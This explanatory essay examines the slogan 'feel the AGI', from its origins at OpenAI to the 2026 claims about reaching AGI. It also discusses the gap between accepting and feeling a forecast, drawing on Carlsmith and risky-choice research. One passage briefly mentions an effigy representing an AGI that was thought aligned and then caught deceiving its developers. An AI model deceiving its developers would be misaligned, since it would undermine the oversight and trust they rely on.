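# "Feel the AGI": felt and abstract belief in imminent advanced AI inside the labs

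## Where does "feel the AGI" come from, and how did it spread?

"Feel the AGI" is a slogan that staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were chanting by the end of 2022 and that people across the AI industry have since taken up. Someone who claims to feel the AGI usually means both that human-level artificial intelligence will arrive within a few years and that this prospect has become real to them in a way it once was not. People making forecasts do not usually add the second claim. Part of the slogan's appeal seems to be that many people in the field have noticed that they agreed for years with arguments for the early arrival of AGI without really expecting it to happen.

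AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every step. Other definitions are looser or concern something different. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* traces the term to a small group of researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines in the 1990s, when the field was in a slump and, one of them recalls, anyone who talked about the idea was taken for a nutcase. In the older sense, a system is general if it can work on many kinds of problem, regardless of how well it does on any of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic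 but is not general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the first large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) were already general, if barely articulate, so he dates AGI to several years ago. Most people who use the term today mean something more demanding, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, and the slogan normally refers to this.

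In AI, a timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or some other level of capability will arrive. A short timeline is one of a few years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave one in April 2025 when he said that AGI would come "within three to five years". Fortune (2025) later contrasted that remark with his change of tone. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, or labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

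Having a short timeline and feeling it are different states. Suppose a company tells an employee in March that her office will close in December. She believes it. If a friend asks, she says that the office is closing, and she would bet money on it. She also renews her annual parking permit and volunteers to organise the Christmas party. In September a man comes round with a tape measure to price the furniture, and that evening she sits down and rewrites her CV. The tape measure told her nothing new. Her forecast was the same one she had held since March, but until that afternoon it was only an accepted forecast, one that she endorsed when somebody asked. Afterwards it was a felt expectation: it came to mind unprompted, stirred some emotion and got into her plans without a reminder. The difference between the forecast a person accepts and the future that he or she feels is coming is the felt-belief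 gap. (Whether she was foolish in March is another question. She may have had better things to do than mourn an office with nine months left to run.)

The people who first chanted "feel the AGI" had joined a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI, so presumably most of them already believed it was possible.

### A party, a retreat and a bunker

The public learned of the chant through reporting on a boardroom fight at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with the support of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member. Within days Altman was back and Sutskever had publicly regretted his part. While the outcome was still undecided, The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Hao had been doing interviews for a book about the company, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote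 in a blog post that the article had details he had seen nowhere else. Several of the details people remembered were about Sutskever.

Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco after ChatGPT's release on 30 November. He already used the phrase often around the office, and staff had made it into a Slack reaction emoji. The article's wider portrayal of him as a chief scientist who had begun to act like a spiritual leader relies on three unnamed employees who had worked with him.

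Hao and Warzel report that Sutskever burned the effigy on a different occasion, a 2023 retreat for the company's leadership. He had commissioned the wooden figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Their sources were two unnamed people "familiar with the event", who may or may not have been there. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes the scene in more detail and places it at a lodge in the Sierra Nevada. In the book, the figure more specifically represents an AGI that OpenAI had believed to be well aligned and then caught deceiving it.

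Hao and Warzel reported one party, open to staff, and one retreat for leaders the following year. Retellings soon merged the two events. Within days of the first article, press summaries described Sutskever as a man who likes to burn effigies and lead ritual chants, implying that he did so regularly.

The bunker story was published later still, in May 2025, when The Atlantic ran an extract from Hao's book. The extract opens in the summer of 2023, with Sutskever talking to a group of new researchers. When he mentioned what would happen once they were all in the bunker, one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he answered. He explained that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and that the scientists behind it would need protection, and added that going into the bunker would be optional.

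Outlets differ on who witnessed this. Fortune (2025), writing about the book that May, credited "people present at the time", while Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, credited people close to Sutskever. The extract itself, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, attributes the account to one unnamed researcher who was in the room. Hao adds that two other sources confirmed that Sutskever often brought up a bunker. His remark that the bunker would be optional may have been a joke, but how often he returned to the subject suggests that it was on his mind.

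The three stories all rely on anonymous witnesses, and all were reported by Hao, alone or with Warzel, though her book draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. The effigy story is the least secure, because the article cites only two people for it. Hao's reporting isn't the only evidence for the slogan itself, since people at OpenAI were soon using it in public under their own names.

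In the same extract, as Slashdot quotes it, Sutskever tells three board members before Altman's dismissal that he does not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". This is better evidence than any ritual that Sutskever's expectation of AGI influenced his decisions, since someone who thought AGI was a distant possibility would have no pressing reason to care who controlled it. Hao's sources describe the mood in religious terms. The researcher from the bunker meeting told her that some at OpenAI, including Sutskever, believed that building AGI would bring about a rapture. Creative Collaboration's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), a reposted interview with Hao, refers to the company's "religious devotion" to AGI. Critics and former colleagues with a grievance readily use such language, so it should be treated with caution, but it is relevant to what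 OpenAI's president would say about AGI in 2026.

### From staff joke to newspaper column

After November 2023 the phrase also circulated outside the company, alongside the question "What did Ilya see?", a meme based on the idea that Sutskever had turned on Altman because of an alarming discovery in the lab. No such discovery ever came to light, but the slogan is still associated with the meme's assumption that people feel the AGI because they have seen something outsiders have not.

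OpenAI's staff used the phrase on social media, often as a joke and sometimes in earnest. People also used it for different purposes. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling superhuman AI, told his colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" when he resigned in May 2024. In February 2025 Altman, the chief executive, used the phrase to praise a new model, GPT-4.5, when he described testers' reactions to it.

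Leopold Aschenbrenner made an argument for the feeling in *Situational Awareness*, an essay the length of a short book that he published in June 2024 and dedicated to Sutskever. He had worked on Leike's team at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that spring. The essay argues for AGI by 2027 by extrapolating from recent progress. Between 2019 and 2023, he wrote, OpenAI's models went from roughly the ability of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a clever high-school student (GPT-4). He attributed the jump to growth in "effective compute", which had two main components. The computing power used in training grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold, and improvements in algorithms were worth about as much again, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling", the removal of handicaps that keep a model from using the ability it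 already has, for instance by giving it tools and time to work through a problem. If these trends held for another four years, he argued, one should expect a second jump of the same size, from high-school student to something that could do the work of an AI researcher. Such systems could then speed up AI research itself.

Readers can dispute each step, such as whether "preschooler" and "high-school student" belong on a common scale, but the essay states the steps openly, and most of the trend lines were public. It is better remembered for Aschenbrenner's claim that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, had situational awareness, meaning they could see what was coming. The rest of the world, he wrote, would wake up later. This made the feeling a mark of membership in a group. The claim is hard to test because he counts only people who share his forecast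 as seeing what is coming, which excludes anyone who studied the same trends and predicted a longer timeline.

The essay bears most directly on the gap between accepting and expecting in its closing pages, where Aschenbrenner writes about himself. He says he had taken these ideas seriously for years, but abstractly, as models and probability estimates. Now they had become visceral. By his account, much of the change was in how much detail he could picture: the computing cluster on which a lab would train AGI, the rough recipe for the algorithms, and the names of the people who would matter.

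Kevin Roose, who covers technology for The New York Times from San Francisco, brought the phrase to a general readership in March 2025 with a column explaining why he had come to feel the AGI himself. He reported that people around him used the expression routinely. He gave three reasons for taking it seriously: the people closest to the technology were telling him that big changes were near, the models kept improving, and preparing too much for AGI would do less harm than preparing too little. Only the second is direct evidence about the technology, and Roose was fairly open about that. He also predicted that one or more companies would *claim* to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly sooner, but he left open whether the claim would be true.

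For a while the phrase seemed to have peaked. In August 2025 Fortune reported that "AGI fever" was breaking. Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term" on television, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, both called it overhyped. Schmidt, four months after forecasting AGI in three to five years, was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman machines. His two statements are compatible, since he could expect AGI by 2030 and still think that companies were neglecting useful products because of it. People in the industry wanted to talk about AGI differently, which may or may not have reflected a change in what they expected.

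### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The talk returned in 2026, when OpenAI's leaders described advanced AI as already here or close. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said earlier in the year that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and that it would certainly come within a couple of years. In July, Altman said on a podcast that the world was now in the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve faster than people can predict or control. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quoted him recalling that ten years earlier he and his colleagues used to discuss the idea over lunch "in a very not-serious way". It is striking that the founders of a company that set out to build AGI talked this way, but it fits a forecast they accepted in the abstract.

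On 3 September 2026 Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model. He called it a generational leap and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether this model met the definition. He closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Roose's forecast had come about half true, since Brockman had made the claim personally but the company, as Business Standard noted, made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

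*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also admitted that AGI had come in bits and pieces, without the single big moment he once predicted. At the 2022 party, staff were meant to feel a machine that did not exist yet. By 2026 Brockman was using the same verb about a machine already on sale, with the feeling taking the place of a measurement.

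A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that contracts no longer depended on the term and that AGI was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in the version that Siegler quotes from the trade publication The New Stack. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, had provided that certain revenue payments would end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The news site The Information reported that a 2023 version tied AGI to systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profit. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the two companies amended the deal on 27 April 2026 so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Before the amendment, declaring AGI could have moved a great deal of money and invited a legal fight, but four months afterward an executive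 could do so at the end of a press briefing with little risk.

Critics answered that "AGI" had become a marketing term. López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, a reaction for Spain's Science Media Centre, called the statements a strategy to attract investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed to the company's planned stock-market listing, though it allowed that Brockman might well be right. Altman himself had called AGI a very poorly defined term and "an irrelevant marketing term" only days earlier, on a podcast that the Australian Computer Society identifies as *Sources*. On another podcast, according to Windows Central, he had said that the field never defined AGI at all, though OpenAI's charter defines it in a single sentence.

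The charge of marketing is plausible for the press briefing but much weaker for the slogan's beginnings. The audience in the museum in 2022 was OpenAI's own staff, and by all reports Sutskever meant what he said. An in-house audience does not rule out a sales pitch of a kind, since a chant can serve an employer by keeping up morale and long hours. Sincerity does not rule it out either, because the charge concerns motive, and a person with shares to sell may believe everything they say.

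*OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, in the Swiss newspaper Blick, argued that nobody can refute Brockman's claim as long as AGI is a feeling. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had announced the arrival of AGI after Astra's release. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither he nor Brockman named any definition or test that the model had passed. The lack of a stable definition is a problem for sceptics too. One expert whom ACS interviewed declined to believe that Astra was AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but that is an equally good reason not to claim that Astra isn't AGI.

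The charter's sentence about economically valuable work is still in force, however, and OpenAI has a test that comes fairly close to measuring what it describes. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. The company published a long list of results with Astra but left out GDPval. Tech Trenches concedes that the omission disproves nothing, and that a high score would not prove AGI, because the tasks are one-off pieces of work and a job goes on for months.

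## What do people mean when they say they feel it?

People who say they feel the AGI may mean at least five things. They may mean that AGI comes to mind unprompted when they make a plan, that their emotional reaction is in proportion to a forecast they reached by careful thought, or that they have taken in how much AGI would change. For some people the phrase describes a forecast that is itself a hunch, often picked up from the people around them. Sometimes it describes a reaction to something startling a model has just done, which fades within days. One person can fit some of these descriptions and not others, so two people can disagree about whether she "feels it" while agreeing about everything she has said and done.

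All of these meanings except the momentary jolt appear in *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed advanced AI. The user who started it liked the phrase and applied it to friends, but struggled to define it when asked. Only a few people answered, so the thread doesn't show how people generally use the phrase, but it sets out the alternatives more clearly than the press coverage has.

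Imagine an economist who says, when asked, that there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. She also publishes a forecast of the American labour force in 2045 that covers ageing, schooling and immigration but not AI. Whether this is odd depends on what she means by AGI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks AGI is already here, and someone who used the word as he does could expect AGI by 2030 and a fairly ordinary 2045. But if she means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, does she feel the AGI?

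### AGI comes to mind unprompted

One contributor to the thread thought the phrase was about salience. People who feel the AGI will "automatically remember that transformative AI is a thing that's probably going to happen" whenever it matters, such as when they make a 20-year plan. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.) People who don't feel it will agree that it's probably going to happen when reminded, but then go on making plans or publishing papers that assume it won't.

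The economist seems to fit that last description, but a published paper is weak evidence of what its author has in mind. In *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computer science student asked why economic and political forecasts for 2050 or 2070 barely mention AGI. Some replies said that the experts dismiss it as hype, in which case they don't accept the forecast and have no gap to explain. Other replies gave reasons that would apply even to an economist who does accept it: journals prefer established topics and clever methods, nobody has data on the effect of a treatment that hasn't occurred, and AI has no body with the standing of the international panel that climate forecasters can cite. An economist who commented on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a LessWrong essay about how economists handle the subject,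 called publishing papers on transformative AI "a nightmare" because reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups. An author could think about AGI every day and still leave it out of a paper to get it past reviewers.

A better test would be to ask the economist, before anyone mentions AI, what the biggest uncertainties in her 2045 figures are. If she names AI straight away, she left it out of the figures on purpose. If she talks about birth rates and border policy, and brings in AI only after a reminder, then she doesn't readily think of AGI. Her advice to a doctoral student who wants a research topic that will last twenty years would also be informative, because it doesn't have to satisfy a referee.

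### Grasping the consequences

For another contributor, feeling the AGI means imagining trillions of brilliant autonomous agents covering the Earth with robot factories, not just a better version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and some call-centre workers losing their jobs. The contributor added that economists who forecast that AGI will raise GDP growth by less than 50 percentage points are "definitely not feeling the AGI".

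An economy growing at 52.5% a year doubles in about 20 months, while one growing at 2.5% takes about 28 years. Economists expect much slower growth than 52.5%, even if AI advances rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, asked economists about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can match highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year if it happened. The academic version of the paper compares economists with AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 alongside overall growth of 2.5%.

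The contributor would say that hardly any of these people feel the AGI. But the economists had at least considered the consequences. According to the institute's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they expected the rapid scenario to leave the richest tenth of Americans with 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939. The study also found that experts differ over growth and jobs mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy. So the claim that an economist doesn't feel the AGI in this sense may well be right, but it is largely a claim that she is wrong about economics, and the word "feel" adds nothing to it.

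The 50-point test might even exclude Ilya Sutskever, who led the original chant. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel asked him about an intelligence explosion. Sutskever said very rapid growth was possible but its speed was hard to know, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also said that "it's very hard to feel the AGI", and compared it to talking about being old and frail, which you can try to imagine before you come back to a reality in which you aren't. He thinks most people who work on AI can't imagine AGI either. He seems to use the phrase to mean vividly grasping what is coming, which doesn't require settling on a growth rate.

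*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes a more careful version of the complaint about economists, criticising the assumptions they make before doing any mathematics. Standard models assume that consumers are people, but AI systems that owned capital and had their own goals might spend money too. Standard models also treat people's preferences as fairly stable, and the essay suggests that far more capable systems could change what humans want the way parents can change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes makes the related argument that the terms "labour" and "capital", which are useful to economists elsewhere, mislead them about AGI.

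These are good questions to ask about an economic model, but it is less clear how many published results they overturn. One commenter on the essay asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once a model includes AI consumers, and pointed out that models predicting explosive growth seem to hold. The author named papers by Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell but left most of the detailed criticism to analyses written by an AI model. A reply to Byrnes, in the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, instead attributed the disagreement to most economists, like most academics, doubting that superintelligence is plausible within the next decade or so.

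The imaginary economist can't give that answer, because she has already said 60%. One could test what she has grasped by asking her to assume that AGI arrived in 2030 and redo her forecast. Suppose she borrowed the study's medians for 2050, which InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports. The share of adults in work or looking for it, now 62.6%, falls to 55% with rapid progress in AI and to 59.2% with slow progress. If she treats rapid progress as AGI and slow progress as its absence, her own odds give 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 59.2, or about 56.7%. Leaving AI out would then have put her forecast off by two or three points. She would also have missed a much wider range of possible outcomes, since the economists' 10th percentile for the rapid scenario was 45.5%. If she expects trillions of agents and robot factories instead, her published forecast is close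 to worthless by her own beliefs. She may have left AI out because she forgot about it or because she thinks it would change little, and readers can't tell which from the paper alone.

### A reaction to the evidence, or a substitute for it

The sharpest disagreement in the LessWrong thread is about where the feeling comes from. One contributor defined feeling the AGI as "getting caught up in an information cascade that says AGI is arriving soon". In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, and each new convert makes the belief look better supported. The contributor distinguished this from examining the evidence and building a model of the mechanisms behind AI progress, even if the resulting timeline is just as short.

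Another contributor replied that they had thought carefully about timelines and also felt the AGI. They argued that if careful reasoning leads someone to conclude that a great deal will change within a few years, that conclusion "deserves a reaction". The first contributor answered that an emotional reaction was irrelevant, because they used the phrase to mean basing the prediction on a feeling.

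By then the two were discussing different stages of the same process, one how people arrive at a forecast and the other how it affects them afterwards. The reply is surely right that analysis and emotion can go together. Someone who works out a 60% forecast from trends in computing power can lie awake over it, while someone who heard the same figure at a dinner party may not worry at all. But the reply can't establish how any particular person arrived at their forecast, since people who absorbed one from their friends will often also believe that they thought it through.

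People in San Francisco have plenty of chances to pick up short AGI timelines from others. In the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives there, describes AGI as "a shibboleth", a word that shows who belongs to the group, and says that for believers the specific milestones matter less than "a feeling of existential weight". The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025), said that "person after person" from the labs and from government had been telling him AGI was really about to happen. These well-placed people may have been repeating one another or reporting what they had seen for themselves, so the claim that short timelines spread by imitation needs separate evidence.

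Nobody can tell from the economist's 60% estimate how she arrived at it. One could ask what would make her lower it, since someone with an argument can usually name a result that would count against it, such as two years of stalled progress on long tasks. One could also check whether her estimate changed when new evidence came out or when she changed departments. If she took it from her colleagues, she feels the AGI in the sense of forecasting by feeling, even though the estimate never comes to mind when she plans.

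Her emotions are a separate matter, and the example gives no information about them. She might find her answer upsetting, or she might give it as calmly as she would forecast inflation. The thread gives no standard for how much emotion a 60% chance of AGI deserves, and there may be no correct amount. It is easier to check whether her feelings change with her forecast. If bad news for the field cut her estimate to 10% and she stayed just as excited or afraid, her reaction was never in proportion to the forecast.

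### A jolt from a model

Sam Altman tends to use the phrase for a briefer experience. His post praising GPT-4.5, quoted by BGR, was about a "'feel the AGI' moment". When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer, he wrote "You can feel the AGI", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Agent*. In both posts he recommended a new product by describing what it is like to try it.

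Many people with no commercial interest in AI have had the experience. In *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, Rinehart (2026) reports that the law professor Nita Farahany told a panel about the moment she realised that a language model could produce work to rival a person's. He says that she "got AGI-pilled", slang for being won over to the view that AGI is coming and matters enormously. That description may go too far, because a person can be amazed by what a model does today without drawing any conclusion about 2030. Sun feels "a small surge of unguarded awe" whenever ChatGPT identifies a bird from a photograph, but she writes in the same essay that she wouldn't call herself a believer yet.

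The economist may feel a jolt when a model rebuilds her labour forecast from the raw data in ten minutes and finds a mistake in it. An observer could see it in her face or in her messages to her co-author, but would have to look at her next forecast a month later to learn whether it was more than a jolt.

### The sense used from here on

From here on, "feeling the AGI" on its own means salience together with emotional force, as in the felt expectation of the woman whose office was closing. This is close to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's contrast between what a person expects at a gut level and what they believe in the abstract. Someone can feel the AGI in this sense without having a sound forecast or expecting 50% growth.

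Neither the emotion nor the habit of accounting for AI is enough alone. Ross Douthat, another Times columnist, told the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that he had about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts" after reading Kokotajlo's scenario of machine superintelligence by 2027. But then, he said, his job required him to care about tariffs and the new pope, his children wanted things, and he set it aside. An actuary might put a line for AI in every table because the office template has one, without expecting her own life to change.

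Emotion may help a belief affect what people do. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This half-remembered case makes it plausible that people won't act on a forecast unless they also feel something about it, but one case can't show that this is true.

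Anyone who means one of the other senses needs to say so, because the same claim can be true in one sense and false in another. "Feeling the AGI is no substitute for evidence" is true almost by definition if the phrase means forecasting from a hunch, but it is odd to say to someone who began with the evidence and only later started to lose sleep. Likewise, if a survey found that most engineers at a lab had "felt the AGI", that might mean only that a demonstration had once amazed them. The result would not show how many of them expect to have a different job in five years.

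## How can someone accept the forecast and not expect it?

People can accept a forecast without expecting it because a forecast can rest on argument and trend lines alone, while an expectation seems to depend much more on what a person has lived through and can picture. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades, mostly with small gambles and electric shocks. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the gap in his own thinking and argued that it is often a mistake. The essay is mainly about the risk that AI will destroy humanity, but most of its reasoning applies equally well to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

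### An argument that stayed abstract

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the dangers of AI, at a picnic in 2013. Later he read the arguments and found them strong enough to take seriously, and in 2017 and 2018 he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. AGI still felt abstract to him. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and hazmat suits when he thought about engineered diseases, but for AI he pictured nano-bots, which he wasn't good at imagining. One night at the institute he asked someone passing through the kitchen how he should picture an AI killing everybody, and the person said "whirling knives". A few people he met were frightened or depressed by the prospect, but many more found the argument convincing and still expected life to go on as normal.

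At the time, he took his inability to expect what he claimed to believe as a warning that the argument for it might be wrong. He now gives that warning less weight, partly because he was startled by how fast language models had improved when he tried the ones that came out around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, even though he had expected fast improvement and had no theory about why progress would stop.

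Carlsmith's clearest example is only loosely about AGI. He takes seriously the argument that people may be living in a simulation, though it rarely feels real to him. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about a small simulated town where 25 AI-controlled characters organised a Valentine's Day party, among other things. When he saw the picture of the town, the simulation argument felt more real. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. The year before, he would have thought it very likely that he would see one. He learned almost nothing new from the paper, so it should hardly have moved him.

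Carlsmith discussed this with Trevor Levin, who suggested the phrase "noticing your non-confusion". Surprise usually means that a forecast was wrong. Carlsmith was surprised even though his forecast had been right, which suggests that he had information he wasn't using in his everyday expectations. The woman whose office was closing was in the same position when the man with the tape measure came.

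### Why a foreseeable change of mind should come early

Carlsmith turns this into an argument about credences, the probabilities that people give to statements. Suppose someone thinks a much better model is probably on its way, and can already tell that seeing it will raise her credence in AGI. She has no good reason to wait until she sees it. The rule is that her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks she is to end up there. If A is the claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then:

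credence in A = (chance of E × credence in A given E) + (chance of no E × credence in A given no E)

Suppose a software engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that, within two years, AI systems will be able to complete a month-long software project unaided. She would put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 90% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her credence in AGI by 2032 should therefore be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. But when asked directly, she says 40%, which is 29 points too low.

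She can't consistently keep all four figures, but the sum doesn't show which one is wrong. She could keep the 40% by cutting the chance that the month-long project succeeds to about 29%, or by deciding that a success would bring her to only about 49%. Lowering her estimate for the case in which the project fails wouldn't be enough, because the success case alone contributes 0.63, which is already more than 0.40.

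Carlsmith points out that the rule still allows someone to predict which way she will change her mind. Once the engineer has corrected her credence to 69%, she should be 70% sure that it will rise by 21 points and 30% sure that it will fall by 49. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out (0.7 × 21 and 0.3 × 49 are both 14.7). Even people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely can expect to become more worried as AGI approaches. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall somewhere ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. If no sign appears a mile downstream to rule out a waterfall, the chance rises to 10%. She could have predicted that increase, but not an increase to 50%.

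The rule also limits how likely anyone should think a large change of mind is. Nobody should see more than a 10% chance that her credence will grow tenfold, because the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probability, would then exceed her credence today. So a sceptic who gives AGI by 2032 a 5% chance should be at least 90% sure that her credence will never reach 50%. If she privately suspects that the next couple of models have more than a 10% chance of raising it that far, her 5% is too low.

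Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake in print. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability to the relevant kind of advanced AI existing by then. Together, those figures implied that if he saw such systems built, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. When he imagined seeing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

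He is careful not to rely too much on the arithmetic. Nobody has a probability ready for every belief she might come to hold, and a figure made up on the spot may just be a bad one. In that case, he thinks it is better to say "oops" and move to the right number than to stay near the old one for consistency's sake. He also mentions Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates change with whatever they happen to be thinking about. If so, the engineer's 40% may be what she comes up with on a day when she isn't thinking about month-long projects, rather than a considered view.

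### When is a calm gut mistaken?

Suppose the engineer does the sum, changes her answer to 69% and feels exactly as she did before. She has done everything the rule requires, because it constrains her probabilities and not how she feels about them. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay raised a similar objection. The gut is contrasted with the head because it doesn't follow the rules of probability, so the reader asked why it should be held to them. The same reader complained that a future self can't pass anything back, and that the present self is doing all the reasoning.

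The point about the future self is correct, but it barely weakens the argument. Imagining a future moment helps people find out what they already think. Carlsmith knew enough in 2021 to see that 5% was too low, but he didn't see it until he pictured himself in front of the machine.

The objection about feelings is more serious. Staying calm about a forecast is an error only if the calm reflects a different prediction, and surprise is a fairly good sign that it does. If the engineer gives an AI a 70% chance of finishing the month-long project but would be astonished to see it happen, she is acting on a much lower probability in at least part of her life. She simply isn't an anxious person if the result would be about what she expected.

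Her imagined reaction also has to be a response to evidence. Carlsmith considers people with a phobia of flying, who know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today. He trusts his own future reaction to AI more than their fear, because his future self will have seen more, and because he thinks words like "superintelligence" are hard to understand from a distance. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means. He calls this a judgement, and insists that it must work in both directions, so if his future self met advanced AI and felt relieved, that should count too.

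The calm is also a problem only if it leads to worse decisions. The woman who renewed her parking permit lost money. If the engineer has already chosen her projects and arranged her savings based on the 69% figure, lying awake would only make her tired. Carlsmith himself warns that making a horrible prospect vivid isn't always productive.

Still, gut doubts can be right. "Your gut can be smarter than your head," Carlsmith writes, and most people have heard a persuasive pitch that they couldn't quite believe and later been glad they doubted it. But doubt is evidence against an argument only if the person would have felt differently had the argument been sound. In Carlsmith's example, many healthy people don't feel that they are going to die, but they would feel this way whether or not they were mortal, so the feeling is no evidence of immortality.

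The same test can be done with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose the engineer rarely feels anything about events that are years away, so that she would be calm with 90% probability if AGI is coming by 2032 and with 95% probability if it isn't. Her calm then lowers her credence from 69% to about 68%. Now suppose instead that she has a long record of good hunches about technical forecasts: she has stayed calm about only 30% of those that came true and 90% of those that didn't. Her calm then cuts the odds to a third of what they were, and 69% becomes about 43%. That is close to the 40% she first gave, so her original answer might have been defensible. But she would still have to revise at least one of the figures behind the 69%, and deciding which one might show her what had been bothering her, such as a doubt that finishing a software project has much to do with running a hospital.

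Hardly anyone can have that kind of record on AGI itself. At best, people have one on smaller questions, such as how good the next model will be.

### Forty ordinary years

If a calm gut feeling reflects experience, it matters what that experience consists of. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who had read the odds of a gamble with people who had learned them by trying it out. In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked, getting a sample outcome each time, before deciding which one to play for money.

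Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. One problem offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had pressed the buttons. When the unlikely outcome was a prize, the students who read the odds gambled more often. Offered a sure 3 points or a 10% chance of 32, 48% of them gambled, compared with 20% of those who had pressed the buttons. Students acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were when they had read the odds, and less likely when they had relied on experience.

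One reason is that the students didn't press the buttons many times. The median was 15 presses for each pair of gambles, and in the 32-point problem 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Students also paid more attention to what they had seen most recently. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

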